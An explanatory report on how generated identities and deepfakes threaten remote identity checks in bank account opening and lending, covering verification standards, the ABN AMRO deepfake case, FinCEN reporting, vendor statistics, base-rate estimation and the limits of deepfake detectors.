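# Generated identities and automated identity checks in account opening and lending

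## How remote identity checks work and what they can establish

Remote identity verification is how an organisation decides, without meeting an applicant, whether they are who they claim to be. Banks and lenders use it when someone opens an account or applies for a loan on a phone or computer. The applicant usually photographs a passport or driving licence, takes a selfie or short video, and types in a few personal details. Software compares these with one another and with outside records, and some firms have staff review the doubtful cases. The word "verifier" covers both the software and any staff involved. Firms run these checks to avoid losses and because the law requires them to identify their customers and assess the risk they pose, a duty known as "know your customer" (KYC).

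Generative AI can now make or alter most of what an applicant sends, including the picture of the licence, the face in the selfie and the video. A deepfake is an AI-made or AI-altered recording that passes for a genuine recording of a person. A generated identity is a false identity that relies on AI-made documents, images, video or text. Whether a generated identity is accepted depends only partly on the quality of the images, because a lender that pays out a loan has accepted several claims about the applicant, and each check provides evidence for at most two of them.

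### Four claims in one application

Take an invented applicant, Ruth Keller, who applies through a lender's app for a loan of $8,000. If the lender pays, it has accepted that:

1. the identity exists, meaning that there is a Ruth Keller with this date of birth and this Social Security number (the US government number that lenders use as a general identifier);
2. the document is genuine, meaning that a state issued this licence and nobody has altered it;
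3. the person holding the phone is the Ruth Keller to whom the state issued it;
4. she will repay.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. If a thief applies with Ruth's real licence, Ruth exists and the licence is genuine, but the person holding the phone is not Ruth. An invented borrower can pay on time for a year. Ruth can lose her job and default even if everything in her application was true.

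*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, 2025), the identity-proofing standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates three claims about an applicant. A verifier has to determine that the claimed identity corresponds to one unique individual, confirm that the evidence is genuine and its details accurate, and confirm that the applicant is the rightful owner of that evidence. The guidelines don't cover whether an applicant is suitable for a service, so they don't help a lender judge whether the applicant will repay. A lender that records all three claims as a single "verified" will have trouble working out later which one was false.

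### From the photograph to the payout

Ruth starts by photographing her licence. The software checks whether the format matches that type of licence, looks for security features and signs of tampering, and compares any data encoded in a barcode or machine-readable strip with the printed data. It infers who made the card from how the card looks, but a phone camera limits that inference. The FIDO Alliance's *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2025), a certification standard from an industry body that works to replace passwords, notes that the software may not examine every security feature on a card, since some do not show up in visible light.

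The issuer of a document with a chip protects the chip's data cryptographically, so the verifier can check a digital signature instead of judging a picture. The FIDO Alliance puts such documents in its top tier and notes that US driver's licences have no such chip. Ruth's plastic card has no chip, so the lender has only the picture to judge.

Checking that a document is genuine is also different from checking that it is physically present. Temoshok and colleagues require the verifier to capture the document live and check that it is physically present. The FIDO Alliance leaves physical presence out of the current version of its programme and does not count an unedited photocopy or photograph of a genuine document as inauthentic. A lender buying a product certified for "document authenticity" should find out whether the certification tests covered physical presence.

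Next, Ruth takes a selfie, and the software measures how closely her face resembles the portrait on the licence. A close resemblance is evidence that the applicant is the holder, but only if the portrait is the one the state put there. If someone has replaced it, even a perfect match proves nothing, because the software is comparing the applicant with a picture the applicant chose. The face comparison therefore depends on the document check. Temoshok and colleagues also allow comparison with a portrait in the issuer's own records, which removes this dependence where the verifier can get access. They allow the software to wrongly match two different people at most once in 10,000 comparisons, and to fail to match the same person at most once in 100.

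A liveness check comes with the selfie and tests whether a live person is in front of the camera during the session. The software infers this from the image itself or from how the person responds to a prompt. The check doesn't show who the person is, so a live impostor correctly passes, and the face comparison has to catch them. Temoshok and colleagues set a looser limit for this check than for matching. It must wrongly accept fewer than 7% of impostors' attempts to fool the camera.

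The lender then sends Ruth's name, birth date, address and Social Security number to a credit bureau, a government database or both, and if the records agree, it infers that such a person exists. The value of this check depends heavily on where the records came from. The Federal Reserve's *Detecting Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) explains that when someone first applies for credit under a new identity, the lender's inquiry leads the bureau to create a profile, even if the lender refuses the application. A bureau file may therefore show only that somebody once applied. A match at the Social Security Administration is better evidence because that agency issued the number. Since 2008 it has let paying subscribers check a holder's name and birth date, but in 2019 the answer still usually took several days, too slow for an automated loan decision. The agency planned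 to pilot an electronic version in 2020.

Even a perfect match in the best database does not show who entered the data. Temoshok and colleagues state that knowing a Social Security number is not evidence of identity. A missing or thin record is also ambiguous. A 40-year-old with a six-month credit file fits the pattern of an invented person, but the Federal Reserve warns that immigrants, people who have come out of poverty and former prisoners can have equally short histories.

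In the last step, the credit decision, the lender predicts repayment from income, debts and past payments. The lender assumes at this stage that the identity is real. An invented person's file still produces a score, often a respectable one. According to an estimate by the credit bureau TransUnion, cited by the Federal Reserve, lenders on average write off less than 30% of accounts that probably belong to invented people. The rest look like ordinary customers' accounts for now, so a good payment record is poor evidence that the customer exists.

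### False identities and false pictures

To work out which of these steps a false application threatens, it helps to distinguish applications by the identity they use and by how false material reaches the software.

A stolen identity belongs to a real person, and someone else uses it without consent. For example, a man might apply with Ruth Keller's real name, Social Security number and licence. A synthetic identity matches no real person. Someone assembles it from real and invented details, or invents all of it. An example is "Laura Finch", aged 35, whose Social Security number belongs to a nine-year-old boy. The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud Definition* (2021), written for voluntary industry use, covers using a combination of personal information "to fabricate a person or entity" for dishonest gain.

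The record lookup does little against the man posing as Ruth, because Ruth's records are true. He has to get past the face comparison and the liveness check. Laura Finch's records should give her away if the lender consults a source that shows whose number it is, but a living face in front of the camera proves little in her case. The Federal Reserve reported that some fraudsters apply in person under synthetic identities so that the applicant will seem real.

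Tools built to detect one kind of identity fraud can do badly on the other. ID Analytics, a fraud-detection company that the Federal Reserve cites, found that models built to predict traditional identity fraud failed to flag 85% to 95% of applicants it considered potentially synthetic. The figure is old, and the company had a commercial interest in it and relied on its own judgement of who was synthetic. The accompanying explanation is still convincing. An identity thief has to act quickly, before the victim notices, and the models are designed to detect that haste, but someone using a synthetic identity can take months or years.

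A presentation attack shows a false face or document to a genuine camera, such as when somebody holds a printed photograph of Ruth up to the phone. An injection attack sends the verifier false images or video in place of what a camera records. For example, the lender's software receives a prepared video of Ruth's face and treats it as a live recording. The term "deepfake" describes the content, which can be used in either kind of attack. According to the FIDO Alliance, liveness checks can catch a deepfake shown to the camera, but the defence against injection is to secure the path between the camera and the comparison software.

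The two defences overlap somewhat. Temoshok and colleagues explain that injected video still has to pass the liveness check, so a good check makes injection attacks harder. They add that this will not stop every injection attack, and that all types of remote proofing are vulnerable in some way, including live video calls with a trained agent.

### Why nobody complains

According to the Federal Reserve, lenders usually detect traditional identity fraud sooner because the victim tends to notice it. The victim sees unusual charges on a statement and calls the bank, which then learns that it accepted an impostor.

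Laura Finch will never call to report fraud, because she is not a real person with statements to read or a credit history to protect. The boy whose number was used to create her identity is a victim of a sort, but he has no reason to look at a credit report for years. The Federal Reserve observes that the real details in synthetic identities often come from children, the elderly or homeless people, who are less likely than others to check their credit reports.

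So the lender hears of no problem until the payments stop, and the account then looks like its many other defaults. The collections team cannot find the borrower, but people who owe money are often hard to find, and further investigation may cost more than it could recover. The lender writes off the debt as an ordinary credit loss. The difference between fraud and bad debt is whether the account holder is real and ever intended to repay, and by this stage the lender may have no affordable way to establish either.

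The Federal Reserve's *Miscategorization of Synthetic Identity Fraud*, a guidance sheet for lenders, explains that a lender that mistakes this fraud for an ordinary credit loss has no reason to search for other accounts with the same address, number or device. The mistake also corrupts the data used to train fraud software, which then treats a synthetic borrower's behaviour as that of a legitimate customer. The Federal Reserve warns that the same invented person can also return with a clean file, because credit bureaus remove an ordinary delinquency after seven years.

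A lender's own fraud records are a poor guide to how often its verifier fails, because they will contain most of the stolen identities but an unknown fraction of the synthetic ones. A low count of confirmed synthetic cases could mean that the verifier stops nearly all synthetic identities or hardly any of them.

### Two kinds of error, in 1,000 applications

To measure a check's accuracy, a tester needs documents or faces already known to be genuine or false. The false acceptance rate is the share of false documents or identities that the check accepts. The false rejection rate is the share of genuine documents or applicants that it rejects. Reports on liveness tests call the false acceptance rate for presentation attacks APCER (attack presentation classification error rate) and the false rejection rate BPCER (bona fide presentation classification error rate).

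For automated document checks, Temoshok and colleagues allow each rate to be at most 0.1, or 10%. Suppose that 1,000 people apply to Ruth's lender, that 20 of them send false licences, and that the document check performs exactly at those limits. The applicants are invented:

| | Check accepts | Check refuses | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Genuine licence | 882 | 98 | 980 |
| False licence | 2 | 18 | 20 |
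| Total | 884 | 116 | 1,000 |

The check accepts 2 of the 20 false applicants and refuses 98 of the 980 honest ones, so the false acceptance rate and the false rejection rate are both 10%. Of the 116 applicants it refuses, 98 are honest, or 84%. This share is high because false applicants are rare. Their share of all applicants before any check, here 2%, is called the base rate. It does not affect either error rate, but it strongly affects how likely a refused applicant is to be honest.

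Making a check stricter usually reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, and making it more lenient does the reverse, so a vendor that quotes only one of the two rates has disclosed little about the check's accuracy. Temoshok and colleagues calculate both document rates over only the documents that the system processed. An applicant whose old phone cannot take a readable picture may therefore never get a loan, yet may not be counted in the false rejection rate. The FIDO Alliance has separate measures for failures to capture a document and failures to extract its data, and a buyer should ask for those too.

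Each rate also describes a single check, but Ruth has to pass all of them. If the document check refuses 10% of honest applicants and the face comparison refuses 1% of those who remain, about 109 of every 1,000 honest applicants fail one of the two checks. The document check's false acceptance rate doesn't cover the thief with Ruth's real licence, because the licence is genuine and accepting it is not an error in that check.

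### What the law asks of a bank

In the United States, a bank's basic KYC duty comes from the Customer Identification Program rule. *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, in the eCFR (the government's continuously updated online edition of federal regulations), gives the rule's text as of 20 July 2026. A bank must have written, risk-based procedures for forming "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer". Before opening an account, it must normally obtain the customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number. For a US person, that is a taxpayer number, usually the Social Security number.

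The bank must then verify the identity within a reasonable time after the account opens. It may use documents, other methods such as comparing the customer's details with credit bureau records, or both. Its procedures must cover customers who never appear in person. For cases where the bank cannot form a reasonable belief that it knows who the customer is, they must also specify when to refuse the account, on what terms the customer may use it during verification, when to close it, and when to report suspicious activity to the government. Permission to verify afterwards suits a deposit account better than a loan, because a borrower may have taken the money before the bank finishes checking.

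The rule does not mention selfies, liveness checks or AI. As worded, its standard applies to the bank's procedures, so accepting one impostor does not by itself show a breach. Similarly, the FDIC (2024), the federal deposit insurer, instructs bank examiners that minor weaknesses alone do not make a programme inadequate. But a bank must do more than collect the four details. FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, says in its official answers to banks' questions that a bank should supplement them with risk-based verification where appropriate, and that the identification programme is only one part of the bank's anti-money-laundering duties.

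The rule has loosened a little in practice. A June 2025 order lets banks obtain the taxpayer number from a third party instead of the customer (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). On 31 July, the Federal Reserve extended the option to the banks it supervises, according to *Fed joins agencies in allowing banks to access tax ID numbers* (2025), a note by the law firm Orrick. The loss to security is probably small, because being able to recite the number proves little about an applicant's identity.

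Larger changes may follow. The White House's *Restoring Integrity to America’s Financial System* (2026), an executive order of 19 May, gave the Treasury and the bank regulators 180 days to consider stronger identification requirements. FinCEN proposed new rules on 17 November, but they deal with the people who own or control business customers, so an individual such as Ruth would notice no difference. WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), another law firm's summary, confirms that the proposal does not extend to other requirements under the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering.

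The NIST guidelines are far more specific than the rule, but only federal agencies have to follow them, so a private lender may ignore them. Besides the error limits, Temoshok and colleagues require a check of death records and forbid verifiers to use questions about personal history as proof that an applicant owns an identity. Verifiers must take technical measures to confirm that images come from a real camera, and must examine all submitted media for signs of forgery. They must test the software that does this against known forgeries and make the miss rates available to the organisations that rely on it. Face matching may perform at most 25% worse for any demographic group than for applicants overall. After a successful check, a notice goes to a validated address with instructions for anyone who never applied. The notice gives the victim of a stolen identity an early chance to object but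 does nothing about synthetic identities.

NIST's controls address threats such as forged documents and impersonation. Attackers may use AI to carry out or scale up such attacks, but NIST does not treat AI as a separate threat. Its guidelines grade the assurance a process can give on three levels. A remote application can reach the second, which Temoshok and colleagues designed to protect against theft of evidence and "basic evidence falsification". The third level adds protection against advanced falsification and requires a trained agent to deal with the applicant directly, at a site the verifier controls.

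## How often generated identities are known to have passed

Generated identities have passed remote checks at real banks. In June 2026 a Dutch court sentenced a man who had opened dozens of accounts with altered selfies, and US banks have reported other cases to the government. How often this happens is much less clear, because the larger counts rest on weaker evidence. Courts have examined a few cases closely. Banks have reported more, but they only have to suspect fraud to file a report. Security companies count thousands of attempts, but many of these may have failed, and the companies sell protection against them. Projections are weaker still, because they start from one of these counts and assume that the trend will continue.

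### The ABN AMRO case

ABN AMRO, a large Dutch bank, asks new customers to submit a photo of an identity document and then take a selfie. According to DutchNews.nl's *Man opened 46 bank accounts using deepfakes and stolen IDs*, prosecutors told the Amsterdam district court in March 2026 that a Dutch man had used this process to open 46 accounts in other people's names.

The documents belonged to real people. Some came from social media, and others from people who had answered an advertisement for a flat in Amsterdam on Marktplaats, a private sales website, and had sent copies when the advertiser asked for them. The selfies showed the man's own face, altered to resemble the person on each document. ABN AMRO started an investigation after one application combined a woman's identity document with a selfie of a man, and this led it to the others.

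The man denied knowing about the deepfakes. He said he had photographed himself at his computer for a job making AI-generated TikTok videos, and that someone else had taken over the computer remotely and generated the images. But several of the photographs and documents were on his phone, and he had transferred money to some of the accounts. When the court asked how the original photographs had reached his phone, he said they may have come through links on Telegram.

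The court did not believe him, and on 17 June 2026 it sentenced him to 30 months in prison, six of them suspended, according to Drimble's *2,5 jaar cel voor man die foto´s vervalste om bankrekeningen te openen* (2026), a news aggregator's extract from a report by the public broadcaster NOS. Prosecutors had asked for that sentence and for €6,240 in compensation for the bank. The court awarded more than €13,000, according to another Drimble extract, *Celstraf voor oplichten van ABN Amro met behulp van deepfakes* (2026). The June coverage puts the number of accounts at 47 instead of 46.

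The case involved only stolen identities, so a record lookup would have raised no alarm. Lenders can't learn from it whether invented people such as Laura Finch pass identity checks.

The face comparison was the check that failed. NIST's limit on false matches offers little reassurance here, because testers normally measure that rate on unaltered photographs. Brightside's *Deepfake Bank Fraud*, an analysis by a company that sells security training, notes that public reporting does not establish how the pictures reached the bank's software, so they may have been presentation attacks or injection attacks. Brightside also says that a human reviewer noticed the mismatched selfie after the software had missed it. That is plausible, but Brightside sells training and so has a reason to prefer an account in which a person noticed the problem.

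The man kept opening accounts for months, according to Drimble's *Man opende 47 bankrekeningen bij ABN Amro met deepfake-foto`s van slachtoffers* (2026). Criminals used the accounts for bank-helpdesk fraud, in which a caller pretends to work for the victim's bank and talks the victim into moving money, among other things. The compensation is less than €300 per account. If that is close to the bank's real loss, most of the harm fell on other people, and a bank that looked for false customers only among its own losses would have had little reason to look at these accounts.

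A second man may come to trial. Police arrested a 38-year-old from Almere on 28 October, and the Amsterdam court has extended his detention by 30 days, according to Omroep Flevoland's *Almeerder (38) langer vast voor oplichting bank*. The broadcaster does not name the bank but mentions a co-defendant who was sentenced to two and a half years in June, so this is almost certainly the same case. If so, the bank went to the police in May 2025, 13 months before the first sentencing. Court findings are reliable partly because courts work slowly, but this also means they describe checks and deepfakes from about a year earlier.

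The figure of 46 or 47 accounts also covers only the man's successful applications. Calculating his success rate would require the number of his applications that the bank refused, and calculating how common such accounts were would require the total number of accounts the bank opened in those months. The bank found this group because of one glaring mismatch, so the case can't be used to estimate the number of impostors who were more careful.

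### Other arrests and charges

Hong Kong police arrested eight people in a similar case in April 2025, according to Brightside. The group allegedly used 21 stolen identity cards to make 44 applications for bank accounts, about 30 of which succeeded. The identities were again stolen, and the face comparison was again the check that failed. Because this is a second-hand account of an arrest, it is weaker evidence than the Dutch conviction, but it includes the failed applications, so a success rate can be calculated, at roughly 68%.

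That rate probably doesn't apply to banks or impostors in general. Police are more likely to hear of a group that opens 30 accounts than of one that fails 44 times in a row. The applications are also not independent tests, because a method that gets past a verifier once will tend to work again until somebody changes the verifier. The figure is best read as evidence that a check can fail badly against one group, even if it works well against most others.

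There is less evidence about invented people, apart from student-aid fraud, which a later section covers with other loan losses. Keesing Technologies' *Beyond frictionless KYC*, a vendor's blog post, mentions charges that the US Internal Revenue Service announced in March 2026 over a scheme that used synthetic identities to open bank accounts under false names. Charges do not prove that the scheme happened as alleged. Synthetic identity fraud is also much older than generative AI, so a case of this kind need not involve a generated identity.

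This gap may exist partly because there is no victim who could complain or testify. Synthetic identities are not necessarily rare, even if courts see mostly stolen ones.

### What US banks reported to FinCEN

US banks must report suspicious activity to FinCEN, which summarised their reports about deepfakes in an alert on 13 November 2024 (FinCEN, 2024). Reports of suspected deepfake use had increased from 2023 onwards. Criminals had altered or generated images for driving licences and passports, and had combined AI-made images with stolen or wholly invented personal details.

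FinCEN found that people had opened accounts with identities that the banks suspected were AI-generated, and had used the accounts to receive and launder money from other frauds, including cheque, credit card, loan and unemployment-benefit fraud. FinCEN does not separate the successful stolen identities from the successful synthetic ones, but the reports are the best public sign that the problem extends beyond a few prosecuted groups.

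A bank can file a report on suspicion alone, and an employee who sees an odd licence photo may not be able to tell AI generation from ordinary photo editing. The alert also describes an increase without giving the number of reports. Even a total would be hard to interpret, because two banks can report the same person and one report can cover many accounts.

Banks often discovered the false documents only when they rechecked the files of customers they had already accepted. FinCEN says an online search may show that an identity photo matches one in a gallery of AI-generated faces. In other cases, something else about the account prompted a closer look. FinCEN's examples include withdrawals immediately after deposits, similar accounts that appear to act together, and access from an internet address that doesn't fit the customer's profile.

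The number of cases a bank finds depends on which files its staff reopen. An account that moves stolen money may attract attention within days, while an invented borrower who keeps making payments may attract none. Reported cases therefore probably overrepresent accounts meant for quick use relative to those meant for long-term use.

FinCEN's alert also affects any later count. In it, FinCEN asked banks to include a specific key term in their reports of deepfake fraud, which should make the reports far easier to find. But few if any earlier reports can have contained that term, and bank staff who have read the alert's warning signs will recognise cases they would previously have missed. A steep rise in labelled reports during 2025 would therefore be poor evidence that fraud had increased.

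INTERPOL's member countries are also reporting more AI-assisted synthetic identity fraud, according to Keesing Technologies' summary of INTERPOL's March 2026 fraud assessment. The assessment has wider coverage than FinCEN's alert, but the same questions apply about what each country counts and how hard it looks for cases.

### 8,065 attempts against one lender

The security company Group-IB counted 8,065 attempts to defeat one lender's liveness check between January and August 2025, or about 33 a day. The figure counts attempts, so it doesn't measure how many frauds succeeded.

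A security company can count only the attempts it recognises. It may recognise some after the lender has accepted the applicant, but an attack that nobody detects looks like a genuine customer in the records. The count of 8,065 is therefore consistent with no successes or with many. It would also rise if the company improved its detection, even if the attackers changed nothing.

The number of attackers is just as uncertain. Someone the software refuses can often try again straight away, so the 8,065 attempts might have come from 8,065 people or from 200 people who each tried about 40 times. The difference matters to a lender because 200 people are much easier to block.

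The count also leaves out the number of honest applicants, so readers can't work out what share of checks were attacks. Attacks made up about 8% of liveness checks if the lender ran 100,000 in those eight months, but fewer than one in 1,000 if it ran 10 million. The count does show that at least one lender faces such attacks every day, and a similar lender that has recorded none has reason to question whether its software can recognise them.

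### Where a "twentyfold" increase came from

Some of the most quoted figures are about growth. In *Deepfakes and the AI Arms Race in Bank Cybersecurity*, a speech he gave as a US Federal Reserve governor, Michael Barr (2025) said deepfake attacks had increased twentyfold in three years. His footnote leads to a February 2025 press release from Signicat, a company that sells identity verification, rather than to official statistics. The release's headline reports a 2,137% increase in fraud attempts with deepfakes.

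The arithmetic is correct, since an increase of 2,137% makes a number about 22 times as large. But the figure comes from a vendor's press release, and the Federal Reserve made no measurement of its own, so anyone who cites the Federal Reserve for it is citing the press release secondhand. The speech also changed Signicat's "attempts" to "attacks", which more readily suggests that they succeeded.

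A growth figure of this kind can be accurate and still mislead. Suppose that a vendor checks many more applications than it did three years earlier and that its software has become much better at spotting deepfakes. The numbers below are invented and are not an estimate of what happened at Signicat:

| | Three years ago | Now |
|---|---:|---:|
| Applications checked | 1,000,000 | 5,600,000 |
| Deepfakes among them | 50 | 280 |
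| Share of deepfakes that the software recognises | 20% | 80% |
| Deepfakes counted | 10 | 224 |

The count has risen by 2,140%, because growth in business multiplied it by 5.6 and the better software multiplied it by four. The true frequency is 50 deepfakes per million applications in both periods, so an individual lender faces the same risk as before.

Reporting deepfakes per million applications would remove the effect of the vendor's growth in business, but not the effect of its better detection. A change in customers can also distort the figure. A vendor that started with savings banks and then signed up several cryptocurrency exchanges might see its average rise sharply without any change at the savings banks. If the vendor has also widened its definition of a deepfake to include lightly edited photos, some of the growth comes from counting those photos.

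These problems can also make the vendor's count understate growth. If deepfakes have improved faster than the software, the vendor now detects a smaller share of them. The real increase could be larger than 22-fold or much smaller. The vendor could remove much of this doubt by running its current software on a random sample of stored applications from both periods, limited to customers it had throughout. A lender given such a figure in a sales meeting should ask for that comparison and for the number of false applicants that the vendor's customers accepted.

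Brightside cites vendor reports in which deepfakes make up about one in five biometric fraud attempts. This is a share of fraud attempts, so if 1% of a lender's applicants attempted biometric fraud, about 0.2% of all applicants would be using deepfakes. The share could also rise without any increase in deepfakes if criminals stopped using printed photographs. Brightside advises treating such numbers only as a sign of the trend's direction, because most come from companies that sell deepfake detection and their methods aren't comparable.

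Reports from banks and national authorities also show an increase, and they don't depend on a single vendor's software, so the increase is probably real, though its size is unknown.

Figures for deepfake fraud in general are even less directly related to account opening. Barr cites a survey in which more than 10% of companies reported deepfake fraud attempts, but a company could answer yes because of one fake phone call. He also describes the theft of $25 million from the engineering firm Arup, in which an employee met a deepfake of the firm's finance chief in a video meeting. That theft did not require a bank to accept a false applicant.

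Projections have all of these weaknesses, and they also depend on when growth will slow, which a past growth rate can't show. Suppose that 5% of a lender's applicants used deepfakes today. If that number grew another 22-fold in three years while total applications stayed the same, deepfakes would make up about 110% of applications, so growth would have to slow before then.

### Why a lender does not know its own base rate

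The worked example in the previous section assumed a base rate of 2%, but a real lender needs its own figure. It cannot get one from any of the public counts, and its own records are less useful than they seem.

A hypothetical lender receives 100,000 applications in a year. Its verifier accepts 95,000 applicants and refuses 5,000. Over the following year, the lender learns from complaints and reopened files that 190 of the accepted applicants had used false identities, but nobody investigates the applicants it refused.

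Based on the known cases, the base rate was 0.19% if all 5,000 refused applicants were genuine and about 5.2%, or 27 times as high, if all were false. Neither figure counts the false applicants whom the lender accepted and never discovered.

A lender learns the truth about an applicant mainly by accepting them and seeing how they behave, which it can do at least some of the time. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. When a lender refuses someone for suspected fraud, the file keeps that label whether or not the suspicion was correct. Software trained on these files learns to repeat the old verifier's mistaken refusals.

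There is a way to estimate the base rate without following anyone up, if the lender trusts the error rates from its vendor's tests. Some refusals are false applicants caught and the rest are honest applicants refused by mistake, which gives:

base rate = (share refused − false rejection rate) ÷ (1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The lender refused 5% of applicants. Suppose the vendor's tests show a false rejection rate of 4.3% and a false acceptance rate of 34%. The formula then gives a base rate of (5 − 4.3) / (100 − 4.3 − 34), or about 1.1%.

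The result is very sensitive to the false rejection rate. If the true rate is 4.8%, the base rate comes out at 0.3%. If it is 3.8%, the base rate is 1.9%. A laboratory's volunteers could easily differ from the lender's customers by half a percentage point in either direction, which is enough to produce this sixfold range. Laboratory tests, which a later section covers, also use attacks that the testers chose, so the false acceptance rate may not apply to the attackers this lender gets.

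### Random audits

A more direct method is to thoroughly investigate a random sample of both accepted and refused applicants. Random selection gives customers who look ordinary the same chance of being investigated as everyone else in their group. Banks in FinCEN's alert often reopened only suspicious files, which works well for catching criminals but gives a poor estimate of how many there are.

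Suppose the same lender investigates 1,000 accepted and 400 refused applicants:

| | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| All applicants | 95,000 | 5,000 |
| Investigated at random | 1,000 | 400 |
| Found to be false | 4 | 60 |
| Estimated false applicants in the whole group | 380 | 750 |

Scaling up four in 1,000 (0.4%) gives 380 false applicants among the 95,000 accepted, and scaling up 60 in 400 (15%) gives 750 among the 5,000 refused. The lender therefore had about 1,130 false applicants, a base rate of 1.1%.

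The lender can also use the audit to calculate both error rates for its own applicants. It accepted 380 of the 1,130 false applicants, a false acceptance rate of 34%, and refused 4,250 of the 98,870 genuine applicants, a false rejection rate of 4.3%. It now has reason to think that the 190 false customers it already knew about were only half of those it had accepted.

These estimates are rough, mainly because the auditors found only four false customers. At the usual 95% confidence level, four in 1,000 is consistent with about 100 to 970 false customers among the 95,000. The false acceptance rate could then be between 12% and 56%, even if the estimate for refused applicants were exact. If the auditors had found no false customers, there could still have been as many as about 285 among the 95,000.

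The lender can learn more from the same amount of auditing by sampling some groups more heavily and adjusting the estimate to account for this. Suppose that the verifier's scores mark 5,000 of the accepted applicants as borderline. The auditors investigate 500 of those and 500 of the other 90,000, the clean group. They find 20 false applicants in the borderline group, which implies 200 in total, and one in the clean group, which implies 180. The estimate is again 380, but nearly half of it now depends on one case. Auditors find far more false applicants per day of work in the borderline group, but the most convincing generated identities will end up in the clean group. A lender that audited only the borderline group could therefore see its audit results improve while it accepted more false applicants.

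Auditors need better evidence than the original check used. If they run the same selfies through the same software, they will get the same answers and conclude that the verifier never makes a mistake. They might instead contact the named person at an address from an independent record. They will often be able to establish that Ruth Keller never applied, but not whether AI made the picture in her file. The lender can therefore estimate the number of false applicants more confidently than the number of generated ones.

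Refused applicants are harder to audit than accepted ones because many will not reply. If the auditors cannot reach 100 of the 400, some of those may be impostors who have disappeared, and others may be honest people who no longer want to deal with the lender. If all 100 were genuine, 15% of the refused applicants were false, as in the table. If all 100 were false, the share was 40%, and the overall base rate was 2.4% instead of 1.1%. The lender should report that range rather than leave out the 100 without saying so.

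An audit of applicants refused by identity checks has to investigate them without first giving them accounts. A lender could test whether its credit rules are too strict by approving a few applicants it would normally refuse and seeing who repays. The same method works badly for identity checks, because a synthetic borrower may repay for a long time and a US bank's own KYC procedures may require it to refuse the account.

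Fraudulent accounts also come in clusters, which a random sample can easily miss. If one man had opened 47 of the 95,000 accepted accounts, as in the Dutch case, a random audit of 1,000 would have had only about a 39% chance of including any of his. Finding one would probably have been enough to lead auditors to others, because they could then have searched for accounts with the same phone, address or face, and ABN AMRO's own investigation did start from a single selfie.

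## Detecting generated documents, faces and video

A verifier can check for a fabricated applicant by examining the pictures, the applicant's movements, or the device that supplies the video. Researchers have published work on five methods, which rely on different evidence and fail for different reasons. All but one can work when the applicant is new to the lender. The exception is camera sensor fingerprinting, which requires pictures the applicant took earlier.

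| Method | Signal | Main assumption | Cost to an honest applicant | Works at first contact? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive image analysis | Traces that generation or editing leaves in a picture | New fakes leave traces like those the software has learned | No extra effort, but some risk of refusal | Yes |
| Random requests to move | Faults that appear when a false face has to move on demand | Attackers' software cannot render every movement cleanly in real time | Extra time, and some people cannot make the movements | Yes |
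| Comparison with the document photograph | Changes in the apparent identity during the video | The photograph is genuine | No extra effort, but some risk of refusal | Yes, if the document is genuine |
| Virtual camera detection | How the camera responds to requests from software | Physical cameras and programs that imitate them respond differently | No extra effort, but an unusual device may fail | Yes |
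| Camera sensor fingerprint | A faint pattern that one sensor leaves in all its pictures | The customer still uses the same camera | About 20 pictures in advance, and again after changing phones | No |

### What an AUC of 95% means for a lender

Most studies of these methods report the AUC (area under the curve). A detector gives every video a suspicion score, and the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine video. A perfect detector has an AUC of 100%, and one that guesses has an AUC of 50%.

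A lender also has to choose a threshold and either refuse or look more closely at everyone who scores above it. The AUC does not give the error rates at that threshold. If the scores of genuine and fake videos form two bell curves of equal width and the AUC is 95%, a lender that refuses only 1% of genuine applicants will miss half of the fakes. To catch 85% of the fakes, it would have to refuse 10% of genuine applicants. Few lenders would want to rely on such a check alone.

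### Traces of generation in the picture

Passive analysis examines pictures that the applicant has already sent. Honest applicants do nothing extra and may not know that the check exists.

Developers train the software on thousands of genuine and fake pictures, and it finds features that separate the two groups. Many older deepfakes consist of a generated face pasted into a real video frame. The pasted area has slightly different image statistics from its surroundings, and a detector can learn to recognise that mismatch. Another trace comes from a generator's last stage, the decoder, which turns the model's internal numbers into pixels and leaves a faint pattern in everything it produces. A person may be unable to see either trace.

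### Why 99.9% can fall to 52%

*Deep Learning Models for Robust Facial Liveness Detection* (Kuznetsov, Frontoni and colleagues, 2025) reports an average accuracy of 99.9% for its best liveness detector. That detector was trained on several datasets combined, which included pictures much like those in its test. When detectors trained on one dataset were tested on others, average accuracy fell from 99% to 52%. About half of the pictures in each dataset were attacks, so guessing would do about as well.

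A detector learns whatever separates genuine from forged examples in its training data, which may have nothing to do with forgery. If a laboratory photographed all its masks under the same lamp, the detector could identify them by the lighting alone. That would work on other pictures from the same laboratory but not elsewhere. Kuznetsov and colleagues compared four neural network designs and found no significant difference between them, which suggests that the training data mattered more than the design.

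Their tests covered printed photographs, replayed videos and masks, but no deepfakes. They also filtered out pictures with poor sharpness, contrast or lighting, which a lender cannot do without turning away the people who sent them.

Deepfake detectors have the same problem with unfamiliar generators. *Attribution-Guided Multimodal Deepfake Detection via Cross-Modal Forensic Fingerprints* (2026) describes a detector that did poorly on fakes from new generators because it had learned its training generators' "specific traces, not a general theory of forgery". It still recognised genuine videos well. This kind of failure is hard for a lender to notice, because honest applicants continue to pass and neither complaints nor refusals jump.

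### Recent generators and older detectors

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested nine recent detectors on 271 real videos and 2,420 videos from seven recent generators. All nine had been trained on a 2019 collection of altered faces. One detector had an AUC of 94.3% on an earlier benchmark and 49.8% on the new videos, which is no better than guessing. The best of the nine reached 69.7%. Each clip shows one person speaking for five seconds, in a speech, in an interview or to a camera, so the exact figures may not apply to selfies taken for a bank.

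Volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched some of the clips without sound and recognised 52.6% of the generated ones. Shykula and colleagues call this near chance, but the volunteers wrongly called only 24% of the real videos fake. They were about twice as likely to call a generated video fake as a real one, which is better than guessing but much too weak to justify refusing someone a loan. They recognised 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes from two other recent benchmarks, so the newest generators have made the task harder for people as well.

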